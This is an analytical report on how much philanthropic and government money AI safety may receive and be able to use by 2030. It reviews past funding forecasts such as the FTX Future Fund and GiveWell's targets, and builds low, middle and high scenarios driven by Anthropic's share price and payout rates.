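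With more grantmakers, funders can spend more, at least up to a point. Coefficient's technical safety team roughly tripled its staff in about a year, and its yearly grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. The team thought each dollar still did about as much good as before, though funders may be biased when they judge their own grants.

But grantmakers also need good projects. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, Favaloro, who worked on its technical safety grants, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving, but also that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. In September 2026, Coefficient said instead that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It has started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of ambitious new organisations, and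 it hopes some of the founders will come from the AI companies.

New donors could share grantmakers instead of each hiring their own. Lightcone Commons lets them rely on its evaluators and split the cost of projects with other donors, without committing money in advance. Sharing requires fewer grantmakers, but a few evaluators' mistakes would affect many donors' grants. Other causes also need experienced grantmakers. Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* describes a growing shortage of talent across philanthropy as the new AI wealth arrives.

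### Ways to spend more without many more people

A headcount limit matters less if money can buy safety in other ways. Computing power is the easiest to buy in bulk. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI models that help its researchers with mathematical theory, and on chips for small and medium experiments. If each person in the field used another $1 million of computing power a year, the field could spend $3.7 billion in 2030 with 2,200 people, or $7.7 billion with 4,600, which is more than Chuzeville's donors offer.

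Small grants of computing time would add little to the field's spending. The AI company Thinking Machines offers safety researchers credits of up to $50,000 (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). To spend $1 billion, a funder would have to make 20,000 grants of that size and review the applications for them. To spend billions on computing power, the field would need a few groups with experiments large enough to use it.

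AI systems could also do more of the research. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why donors might pay for AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A donor could then buy research by paying for more computing time, and the number of human researchers would matter much less.

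This is the best reason to think that Chuzeville's capacity figures are too low, but it depends on whether people can trust the results. Software can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Judging whether an experiment shows that a model is honest is harder, especially if an AI system with the same flaws designed the experiment, and human reviewers would then become the bottleneck. In areas where results are easy to check, the field could spend billions with a few thousand people, and Resolution is partly betting on this by concentrating on theory.

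Donors could also offer large prizes. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies poverty, recommends legally binding promises to pay for breakthroughs that markets won't supply. Such a promise can change what companies work on years before anyone collects the money. Prizes suit vaccines better than most AI safety problems, because a clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, while researchers have no agreed test for whether a very capable model is safe. Competing teams also need their own researchers, so prizes reduce the need for grantmakers more than the need for researchers. Prize money would count as a commitment in the year it was promised, but might not reach anyone before 2030.

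Security work could absorb more money because donors can hire established companies to protect computer systems. The 2025 count lists only 21 people at specialist AI security groups, but the wider security industry is much larger. A strict count of AI safety funding could include protecting an AI model from theft, but only a broad count would include defending hospitals or water systems from hackers. A donor could probably spend $1 billion on security, but much of that would fall outside most forecasters' definitions of AI safety funding.

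An insurance-like fund would also need few staff. Donors could put $1 billion into a reserve that pays people harmed by AI systems and charges AI companies less if independent tests find their models safer. That might give companies a reason to be careful, but the reserve wouldn't pay for research. Like a prize, it would make commitments rise much faster than spending.

### Whether charities elsewhere can take the money

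Some nonprofit leaders think worries about charities' ability to absorb more money are exaggerated. In *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) point to MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $26 billion to existing charities since 2019. They cite a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy in which 90 percent of recipients reported stronger finances, expanded programmes and other benefits. Both help run a job-training charity that could gain from new donations, but the evidence is still useful.

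Scott's giving is weaker evidence of how fast AI safety can spend more, because her gifts went to over a thousand organisations and would average about $26 million each over several years. The 2025 count found roughly 110 active AI safety organisations, many with fewer than ten staff, so $5 billion a year would average about $45 million each annually.

The argument for global development is stronger because it has charities and public institutions that already handle huge sums. CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* names BRAC and the International Rescue Committee among organisations that spend at least $1 billion a year. World Bank trust funds paid out $26.6 billion in 2025, 42 percent more than the year before. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few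 years. That increase alone is larger than the total Chuzeville thinks AI safety can use in 2028.

The $50 billion figure is less firm than the title of CGD's post suggests. CGD calls its sample budget very rough, and several of the items are one-time or multi-year costs, so the budget doesn't show that donors could spend the same amount well every year. CGD also sees a shortage of intermediaries who can help donors choose programmes. *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education*, another post in the same series, acknowledges that charities delivering services in person, including GiveDirectly, find it hard to grow. Even so, a charity that already knows how to send cash or deliver vaccines can use another billion dollars much more easily than a research field with 1,100 people.

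AI safety could therefore lose money that donors meant for it. Suppose a donor plans to give a third of their grants to AI safety. If every donor in Chuzeville's model could place only an equal share of the money they offer in 2028, that share would be about 13 percent, and AI safety would receive less than 5 percent of this donor's grants. The donor could leave the rest in a donor-advised fund (DAF) or send it to a charity that can use it now. CGD calculates that a third of Ransohoff's lower estimate for new AI giving would provide more than $12 billion a year for global development.

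Donors who care about several causes will probably move some of the money to other causes. That may do more good than paying for weak safety research, but it would lower the share of giving that goes to safety, which forecasters use to predict funding in later years. Donors who care mainly about AI are more likely to wait, and they risk losing much of the money if they keep it in AI shares. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person asked Claude, which estimated 10 percent, but would have guessed higher themselves. Another replied that money for AI safety might be worth much less after such a crash anyway, since the crash could mean that dangerous AI was further away.

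## How earlier funding forecasts turned out

Past forecasts of AI safety funding have been both too high and too low. In 2021 and early 2022, several well-informed forecasters thought charities would soon have more money than they could spend, but by the end of 2022 one of the two fortunes they were counting on had vanished. A few years later, guesses about how much Anthropic's staff would give were far too low.

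### The boom of 2021

In *Is effective altruism growing?*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours in July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. Moskovitz and Tuna held $22.5 billion of this and the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX held $16.5 billion, together about 85 percent. Todd calculated that the total had grown by 37 percent a year since 2015, with most of the growth in the previous year or two. Donors were spending about $420 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of the total.

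Todd concluded that money was more plentiful than people who could use it well, and he expected this to last at least five more years. He also thought another donor able to give $100 million a year would probably appear soon. On Manifund's list for 2025, no funder except Coefficient reached that amount.

He recognized the main danger, warning that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 percent and that its founders could not sell a large part of their shares without crashing the price. He advised smaller donors to hold investments unlike Facebook and FTX, so that the whole movement would not lose its money at once. But his total still included the FTX shares at full price.

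Todd's forecast for yearly spending turned out much better. He mentioned in passing that $4 billion a year would be three times the level he expected in five to ten years, which implies about $1.3 billion a year at some point between 2026 and 2031. Coefficient alone is on course to give about $2 billion in 2026. Todd overestimated how much wealth would survive, but he also underestimated how quickly donors would spend what was left.

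He also thought the pool would become harder to grow. He wrote that doubling it from $60 billion to $120 billion might require effective altruists to persuade someone as rich as Jeff Bezos, or about ten ordinary billionaires. Anthropic was then a new company and was not in his table. At the November 2026 offer price, its founders' pledge alone was worth $112 billion, though much of that may go to causes that effective altruists don't favour.

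### The FTX Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the Future Fund to pay for projects that could improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, published on 28 February 2022, the fund promised at least $100 million of grants and investments that year and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion.

The fund passed its minimum in less than four months. By mid-June, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It tried three ways of choosing them:

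| Method | Number | Total | Part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff found the projects themselves | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| More than 100 outsiders chose grants from their own budgets | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open call, with over 1,700 applications | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |

Only about 15 percent of the fund's money went to AI, even though AI risk was a leading concern for the people running it. At that share, $1 billion in grants would have included about $150 million for AI. The outsiders put about a third of their money into AI, compared with 7 percent for the staff. The staff made a few very large grants, so one or two different decisions could have changed their percentage a lot. Still, a forecast of AI safety funding based on a donor's general interest in the long-term future should account for who picks the grants.

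The outside grantmakers also gave money away quickly, and the fund usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. So in 2022 a new funder with few staff could commit more than $100 million in a few months, though it might not be able to pay.

### Lost grants and cut plans

Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

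Some grantees lost money they had already planned around. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a Reuters report, describes researchers at leading universities who never received promised funds, and others who were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had received $1.25 million. It had spent little of the money and had other supporters, so it set the grant aside and later returned it to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs, according to its *Funding from FTX*. These grantees had to return money they had already received, whereas forecasters usually treat a disbursement as final.

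The Future Fund's failure also made Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, more cautious. On the day the Future Fund's team resigned, Karnofsky (2022) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. It would keep its existing promises and still make urgent grants, and he hoped to have a clearer plan within about a month. Open Philanthropy lifted the pause in early 2023 but demanded more from each project, because many of the Future Fund's former grantees were now applying too.

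Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had recovered only half of the loss by March 2024. Reducing Todd's figure for Moskovitz and Tuna by the same proportion, and removing the FTX founders' wealth, lowers his $46 billion total to about $18 billion by the end of 2022. That drop of about $28 billion is nearly three times the $10 billion error he had warned was possible.

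Smaller funders had to cut back as well. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold about 40 percent of the grants it would normally have made, starting with the lowest-ranked, because it didn't know how much money it would have. Some applicants waited months without learning that their applications were on hold.

Open Philanthropy had worked alongside the Future Fund and supported some of the same groups, but its forecast was just as wrong. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that his organisation had "very wrongly, in hindsight" predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Removing that expected money more than halved its estimate of future funding for work on catastrophic risks.

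The wrong forecast had already affected grants. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look abundant. After the collapse, the purchase no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard, and the funder asked the owner to sell. Berger didn't think this alone made the grant a mistake. He argued that if none of a funder's grants look poor after its expected funding halves, it was probably spending too cautiously before. That is a fair defence of taking risks, but it offers less comfort to a charity that hired people because of the forecast.

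Open Philanthropy came surprisingly close to its own giving targets despite the crash. Its plan in 2022 was to increase grants from roughly $400 million in 2021 to about $800 million in 2022 and $1.2 billion by 2025. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports grants of over $650 million for 2022, about four-fifths of the goal. He then dropped the 2025 target, but the organisation still gave more than $1 billion that year, including money from outside donors.

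### GiveWell's billion

GiveWell funds global health, not AI safety, but it publishes unusually clear forecasts and results, and it depended on the same donors as much of the AI safety field did. In November 2021, GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* set a target double what GiveWell expected to raise that year. At the time, GiveWell worried about finding enough good projects, and it had so much money coming in that it planned to hold back $110 million for later years.

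Thirteen months later, GiveWell withdrew the projection. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give GiveWell $500 million in 2022, then cut the amount to $350 million. The original forecast had assumed $500 million a year from Open Philanthropy through 2025 and about $450 million from everyone else. The table compares that forecast with the money raised in GiveWell's 2025 reporting year (February 2025 to January 2026), as given in its *Metrics Report 2025*.

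| Source | Expected in 2021 | Raised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient | $500 million | $100 million |
| All other donors | about $450 million | $516 million |
| **Total** | **about $950 million** | **$616 million** |

The forecast of what thousands of ordinary and wealthy donors would give to GiveWell was about right, if slightly low. The entire shortfall came from Open Philanthropy giving less than planned. It changed its plan partly because share prices fell and partly because it had decided to move more of its money towards catastrophic risks, so AI safety gained some of the funding that GiveWell lost.

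In April 2023, GiveWell admitted that it had published a single figure without saying enough about how uncertain it was. For 2025, it instead forecast a range, with a 50 percent chance of raising between $400 million and $800 million. It raised $616 million, near the middle of that range.

The new forecast did worse in the years between. GiveWell raised around $600 million in 2022. The forum post *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024* gives totals of $355 million for 2023 and $415 million for 2024. Another post, *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*, reports that GiveWell had put the chance of a 2023 total that low at under 10 percent. The 2024 total was inside the expected range, but donations from outside Open Philanthropy were $307 million, and GiveWell had thought there was only a one in four chance they would be below $345 million.

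GiveWell may still reach the $1 billion annual target in 2026, one year late. It had committed over $400 million by late July, so it would need about $600 million more in the remaining five months. Coefficient may have caused the delay, but its $1 billion commitment should help and may make the target possible.

GiveWell also deliberately waits to grant the money it raises, and tries to start each year with enough to cover that year's grants. It entered 2025 with $413 million and directed $427 million during the year. Most of the $616 million it raised in 2025 was for later grants. A forecaster who counted the money raised as grants would have overstated its 2025 giving by 44 percent.

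### Guesses about Anthropic that were too low

Before Anthropic's listing, people on AI and effective altruism forums guessed how much its founders and staff would donate. They were far more cautious than forecasters had been in 2021, which was reasonable after FTX's collapse.

One commenter guessed that Anthropic's founders and early employees had earmarked at least $1 billion for effective altruist projects, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. The guess dates from the first half of 2025 or earlier, since a reply put the founders' fortunes at $1–2 billion each, and they were worth far more by that autumn. In another discussion, probably from early 2025, someone offered an even-odds bet that people would donate more than $400 million of Anthropic shares within four years, excluding the company's match.

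The lowest guess came later, around autumn 2025, when Forbes estimated that each founder was worth $3.7 billion. It came from a critic of a forum writer who had used made-up numbers to show how staff might give $7.5 billion over 20 years. The critic thought this was far too high, since very few people donate half of what they own, and suggested $250 million to $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years.

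By November 2026, staff had pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion. That is 23 times the top of the critic's range and three times the figure the critic thought absurd.

The rise in Anthropic's share price explains most of the error. Forbes thought each founder owned a little over 2 percent of the company, so its figure implies a total value of about $185 billion. The $23 billion estimate is based on a valuation of about $1.7 trillion, nine times as much. At the $185 billion valuation, the shares in that estimate would have been worth roughly $2.5 billion. The critic therefore underestimated the pledges by a factor of at least 2.5 even before the price rose.

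Someone else in the same discussion suggested that this was because Anthropic's old 3-to-1 match, which covered up to half of an employee's shares, was an unusually strong reason to pledge. The critic had relied on a survey in which even people who had chosen well-paid jobs in order to donate typically gave about 5 percent of their income, but nobody had offered them a match like Anthropic's.

These guesses were about money donated, but the $23 billion is still a pledge, and it covers every cause. If a tenth to a third of it goes to AI safety, the field would receive about $2–8 billion from the staff's own shares over many years. The lock-up is still in force, and almost none of this money has become AI safety grants. The writer who corrected the critic also worried that busy employees would put off deciding where to give until it was too late to matter.

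The bet about $400 million won't be settled until around 2029. Staff could pass that amount by donating less than 2 percent of what they have pledged, so the person who offered the bet will almost certainly be right unless the shares collapse. The critic's estimate of $100 million for the first few years looks low too, but it could still be close for 2027 if staff leave their shares unsold in donor-advised funds.

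### The Giving Pledge and earlier waves

The Giving Pledge is a longer test of what happens after rich people publicly promise to give money. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Giving Pledge at 15* reports that when the first 40 signers promised half their wealth in 2010, The New York Times put the total at about $600 billion.

That figure was probably much too high from the start. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* found that 32 of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in 2010 were still billionaires in 2025. Together they had $908 billion, up 283 percent since 2010, so they must have had about $237 billion then. Most of the other signers were much less rich. Half of the group's combined fortune in 2010 was therefore nearer $150 billion than $600 billion.

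By 2025, the 2010 signers had given an estimated $206 billion. This is more than half of what they owned when they signed, but almost all of the living signers are still short of their promise because their fortunes grew faster than they gave. Those who are still billionaires would have to give another $367 billion at once to catch up. Anthropic's founders could similarly donate billions of dollars every year and still fall further behind on their 80 percent pledge if the company's shares keep rising.

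Of the 22 American signers who had died, only 8 had kept the promise, though some estates are still unsettled. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank that wants higher taxes on great wealth, had to estimate many of the gifts. But its figures are the most detailed available, and it publishes the data behind them.

Much of the $206 billion has also been slow to reach working charities. About 80 percent went to private foundations, which the donors often control. The foundations of the living 2010 signers held $120 billion in 2023, although half of them paid out more than 9 percent that year, well above the legal minimum. The pledge did produce a lot of charity, but later than the headlines suggested.

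In an August 2026 essay, Geneva Global similarly compares the excitement over AI money to that over earlier supposed turning points in philanthropy: the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations. It argues that the claims made about all of them contain some truth and a lot of exaggeration. It expects the new money to help charities without transforming philanthropy, and warns fundraisers not to neglect other donors while pursuing people at AI companies.

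The comparison is useful but loose, because the essay doesn't measure what people expected from each wave or how much money arrived. A wave can also fall short of expectations for philanthropy as a whole and still transform a small field. An extra $5 billion a year would barely change total American giving, but it would nearly quadruple AI safety funding.

### What the errors have in common

The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. The last column gives the outcome divided by the forecast, so a figure below 1 means the forecast was too high.

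| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Metaculus users | $75.5 million of AI risk grants from Open Philanthropy in 2025 | $324 million | 4.3 |
| July 2021 | 80,000 Hours | $46 billion committed to effective altruism | About $18 billion left by the end of 2022 | 0.4 |
| November 2021 | GiveWell | $1 billion directed in 2025 | $427 million | 0.4 |
| February 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $100 million to $1 billion in 2022 | $132 million awarded by June, some never paid | 1.3 to 0.1 |
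| 2022 | Berger, for Open Philanthropy | About $1.2 billion of grants in 2025 | Over $1 billion | Over 0.8 |
| April 2023 | GiveWell | $400–800 million raised in 2025 | $616 million | 1.0 at the midpoint |
| March 2024 | Berger, for Open Philanthropy | Catastrophic risk grants to double over a few years | AI safety grants alone on course to rise sixfold from 2024 to 2026 | About 3 |
| Around autumn 2025 | Forum writer | $0.25–1 billion donated by Anthropic staff | $23 billion pledged, little yet paid | 23 to 92, for pledges only |

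Share prices caused most of the large errors, both overestimates and underestimates. Forecasters in 2021 started from the peak prices of FTX and Facebook, and those writing about Anthropic in 2025 started from a valuation that rose ninefold in about a year. Both groups treated the latest price as a reasonable guide to the future. A forecast based on Anthropic's current price could easily be several times too high or too low, and the past errors don't show which is more likely.

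Even the starting figures can be badly wrong. In November 2022, Moskovitz said Forbes put his wealth at about half of Bloomberg's estimate, and that Bloomberg's was close but left out about $3 billion in foundations. The exchange appears in a post by Sempere (2022), who calculated that the money available to effective altruism had peaked at nearly $50 billion that summer. Public listings have made Anthropic's value easier to observe, but OpenAI's must still be estimated from private deals.

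Forecasters underestimated Coefficient's yearly giving, which rose from $400 million towards $2 billion. Moskovitz and his wife became willing to spend faster, and Coefficient found more projects it wanted to support. Share prices don't explain the increase, because estimates of Moskovitz's fortune didn't rise over roughly the same period. Forbes put it at $25 billion in 2021, and Fortune put it at $20 billion in late 2025. How fast donors give can matter as much as how wealthy they are, and it may be even harder for outsiders to predict.

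Payments also lagged behind promises in nearly every case. Some of the delay was sensible, as when GiveWell held money for better projects. Some occurred because donors' wealth grew faster than their giving. Some FTX grantees never received the money they were promised. Longer delays leave more time for a share price to fall or a donor to change their mind.

Several forecasts in the table failed for the same reason. The 2022 crash made the forecasts of 80,000 Hours, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund wrong because they depended on the same two fortunes. Many of today's forecasts similarly depend on Anthropic and OpenAI, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

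Wide ranges have worked better than single figures, but even a good range for a distant year may not show a drop in funding before then. GiveWell's revised forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, yet its income fell by about 40 percent in 2023 before recovering. A charity that hired in 2022 based on the long-term forecast would have had to cover the added salaries through the 2023 drop.

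## Low, middle and high scenarios for 2030

Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares will be worth in 2030 or how quickly their owners will give them away, so this report uses three scenarios, with low, middle and high assumptions. Donors and governments offer AI safety $1.1 billion in 2030 in the low scenario, about $4.1 billion in the middle one and $13.6 billion in the high one. Manifund expects private donors to give $1.85 billion in 2026.

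All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, and none of the scenarios comes with a probability. The middle one isn't necessarily the most likely.

### The assumptions

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share price | $35 | $88 | $125 |
| Founders' pledged shares moved into giving by 2030 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Staff pledges and company matches moved by 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
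| Payout rate, founders and staff | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Safety share, founders and staff | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Public Benefit Fund, payout rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Public Benefit Fund, safety share | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| OpenAI Foundation, part of its $25 billion granted in 2030 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation, safety share | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| Other private donors | $800 million | $1,600 million | $2,600 million |
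| Governments | $53 million | $106 million | $212 million |

**Share price.** Anthropic traded at about $88 a few days after its listing and closed near $120 on 3 December (AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) gives $121.04, slightly more than EconoTimes). The middle price assumes a fall of about a quarter, and the high price allows for almost no growth in four years. Some caution is reasonable because insiders can't yet sell most of their shares. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares in its offering, including the banks' extra allotment, while the founders, staff and company have set aside about 3 billion shares for giving. At $35 a share, Anthropic would be worth roughly $630 billion, less than investors valued it at in May 2026 but more than in February.

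**Shares moved.** The founders have set no timetable and can withdraw their pledge, so the low scenario assumes that only a fifth of their pledged shares reach a charity, foundation or donor-advised fund (DAF) by 2030. Reaching 70 percent would mean moving most of their promised shares within about three years of their lock-up ending. Staff can start sooner and a company match encourages them, so their percentages are higher. But busy employees may put off the decision, so the low scenario assumes that half of their pledged shares and matches haven't moved by 2030.

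**Payout rate and safety share.** The low payout rate is the legal minimum for private foundations, and the middle and high rates are Ransohoff's. The safety shares of 15, 20 and 30 percent are within the tenth to a third that seems reasonable for Anthropic's founders and staff.

**Public Benefit Fund.** Anthropic has announced no safety programme for the Fund, so the low scenario counts nothing from it. The middle and high scenarios assume that the Fund pays out 5 percent a year and gives a small part of that to outside safety research. At $125 a share, Anthropic's board could add another 2 percent of the company to the Fund. The high scenario leaves this out because the board may decide against it, and including it would raise the total by only about $0.2 billion.

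**OpenAI Foundation.** The scenarios assume that the Foundation spends its $25 billion over 20 years (low), 10 years (middle) or 5 years (high). The low and middle scenarios assume that 9 percent goes to safety, based on a strict count from its 2026 announcements. The high scenario doubles this share to 18 percent, which might happen if Paul Christiano persuaded the rest of the board to favour technical research.

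**Other private donors.** The middle scenario keeps giving by established donors at its present total of about $1.6 billion a year. In the high scenario, Moskovitz and Tuna double their AI grants. The low scenario halves every established donor's giving, since a crash that took Anthropic to $35 would probably hurt most of them too. Money that advisers handle for Anthropic's staff counts only under staff giving.

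**Governments.** These figures cover the strict safety work of the British and American institutes. Their budgets halve, stay flat or double.

### The results for 2030

In these sums, the part of the shares moved into giving combines two factors of the chain formula, how much of the promise donors keep and how much is available by 2030. The middle scenario's sums for the new money are:

- Founders: 1.352 billion shares × $88 × 40% × 10% × 20% = $952 million
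- Staff and matches: 0.8 billion shares × $88 × 75% × 10% × 20% = $1,056 million
- Public Benefit Fund: 0.847 billion shares × $88 × 5% × 5% = $186 million
- OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion × 10% × 9% = $225 million

The same calculations with the low and high inputs give the other columns below, in millions of dollars. The figures are unrounded so that they are easier to check, but they are far less certain than they look.

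| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 71 | 952 | 5,324 |
| Anthropic staff and matches | 105 | 1,056 | 4,050 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0 | 186 | 529 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 113 | 225 | 900 |
| Other private donors | 800 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Governments | 53 | 106 | 212 |
| **Total offered** | **1,142** | **4,125** | **13,615** |

Anthropic's founders, staff and Fund supply 15 percent of total funding in the low scenario, 53 percent in the middle and 73 percent in the high. The founders' contribution is 75 times as large in the high scenario as in the low, because four inputs rise together.

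The middle scenario may overstate the founders' giving. In it, they give about $4.8 billion a year to all causes, or 3.2 percent of their Anthropic wealth at $88 a share. If they gave the 1.2 percent typical of very rich Americans, they would supply $357 million for AI safety instead of $952 million, and the scenario's total would be $3.5 billion.

The sums also leave out what happens to the money after donors move it. Grants made before 2030 would shrink the staff's pool by about 15 percent in the middle scenario, unless investment growth offset them. If Anthropic's shares stayed at $120, the middle total would rise to $4.9 billion.

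### From 2027 to 2030

Very little of the new money can arrive in 2027, because lock-ups last until about May for staff shares and about November for most of the founders' shares. This table shows the cumulative percentage of pledged shares that donors move in time for each year's grants.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, low | 0% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Founders, middle | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
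| Founders, high | 2% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Staff, low | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Staff, middle | 10% | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Staff, high | 15% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The next table shows the giving by the founders and staff that results from these percentages, with the other inputs held at their 2030 levels. The Public Benefit Fund starts in 2028 and reaches its full rate in three equal steps, while the OpenAI Foundation grows gradually. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

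| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 0 | 238 | 595 | 952 |
| Staff and matches | 141 | 563 | 845 | 1,056 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0 | 62 | 124 | 186 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 100 | 140 | 180 | 225 |
| Other private donors | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Governments | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| **Middle total** | **1,947** | **2,709** | **3,450** | **4,125** |
| **Low total** | **1,577** | **1,346** | **1,223** | **1,142** |
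| **High total** | **2,883** | **6,957** | **10,741** | **13,615** |

The low and high totals also depend on assumptions about the other sources. In the low scenario, established donors give $1.4 billion in 2027, $1.1 billion in 2028 and $0.9 billion in 2029. The OpenAI Foundation gives $60 million, $80 million and $100 million in those years, and government budgets hold steady until the British settlement ends. In the high scenario, over the same three years, established donors give $1.8 billion, $2.1 billion and $2.4 billion, the Foundation gives $150 million, $400 million and $650 million, and governments give $106 million, $130 million and $160 million.

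In the middle scenario, owners move their shares over several years, so funding doesn't jump as it does in Chuzeville's base case. With existing donors added, that base case is three times as high as the middle scenario in 2028. Gradual growth seems more realistic when hundreds of people decide separately, though a few very large gifts by the founders could still make funding rise sharply in one year.

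In the low scenario, funding falls every year because new money does not fully replace what established donors stop giving.

### How much of it the field could use

The field could probably use about $1.5 billion of private money in 2030 if it grows 21 percent a year, $3 billion if it grows 40 percent, or $7.7 billion if it also buys much more computing power.

The next table shows the usable amount in each scenario under each of these limits, in billions of dollars. The limits apply only to private money, so the amounts also include government spending.

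| Scenario | Offered | Usable, $1.5 billion limit | Usable, $3 billion limit | Usable, $7.7 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Middle | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| High | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

With the $3 billion limit, the field could use about three-quarters of what donors offer in the middle scenario and less than a quarter in the high scenario. In the high scenario, the other $9.5 billion would pay for almost no additional safety work that year, so donors would have to keep it, spend it on computing power or give it to other causes.

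The middle scenario could also accumulate unspent money well before 2030. If the field grew 40 percent a year and spending per person stayed the same, about $3.9 billion would go unused from 2027 to 2030. Part of that wouldn't be idle, because some grants are meant to pay for several years of work.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the middle scenario shows how much each affects the total offered in 2030. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last column uses unrounded totals.

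| Input changed | Total with low input | Total with high input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share price | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Payout rate, founders and staff | 3.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Other private donors | 3.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Safety share, founders and staff | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Founders' shares moved | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI Foundation, both inputs | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Staff shares moved | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
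| Public Benefit Fund's safety share | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Governments | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The total depends most on Anthropic's share price, with each $10 change adding or removing about $250 million a year. The price would matter even more if the scenarios covered a wider range. At $250 a share, roughly double the early December price, the middle scenario's total would be $8.2 billion.

The payout rate matters almost as much. Outsiders can look up the share price every day, but they may not learn how quickly DAFs are paying out until long after the grants are made. A forecaster could therefore estimate the donors' wealth very well and still be wrong about their giving by $1 billion a year.

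Raising all the inputs at once brings the total to $13.6 billion, compared with about $9.9 billion from raising each one separately and adding up the gains. The combined total is larger because a higher payout rate, for example, then applies to a larger and more valuable pool of shares.

Capacity affects how much money the field can use more than the share price does. In the middle scenario, raising the capacity limit from its lowest value to its highest increases usable money by $2.5 billion. With the $3 billion limit, a fall in the share price to $35 would reduce usable money by only about $0.3 billion, because donors would otherwise have offered much more than the field could spend. Cutting the payout rate to 5 percent would make almost no difference.

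### Why one crash would hit several sources

Changing one input at a time understates the danger of a market crash, which would change several at once. If Anthropic's share price fell to $35, established donors halved their giving and the OpenAI Foundation slowed to its low rate, the middle scenario's total would drop from $4.1 billion to $1.9 billion. If founders and staff also moved as few shares as in the low scenario, the total would fall to $1.6 billion.

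Links between funders matter because they make simultaneous losses more likely. Suppose Anthropic's donors, the OpenAI Foundation and the established donors each have a one in five chance of losing most of their money. If those losses were independent, the chance of all three happening would be less than 1 percent. If a single crash in AI shares caused all of them, the chance would be close to 20 percent.

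At least 95 investors own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also hold stakes in both and sell them chips or cloud computing. An investor who loses money on one company may have less to put into the other, and a supplier in trouble could raise costs for both. But the companies also compete, so bad news for one can be good for the other. Anthropic's shares rose in early December while OpenAI was struggling to complete its funding round.

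The OpenAI Foundation has little wealth besides its stake in OpenAI. It entered 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI's value fell as steeply as Anthropic's from $120 to $35, the Foundation's $190 billion stake would be worth about $55 billion. The Foundation could still afford its $25 billion promise, but its board might not want to sell at that price, and OpenAI might have to issue many new shares to pay its bills.

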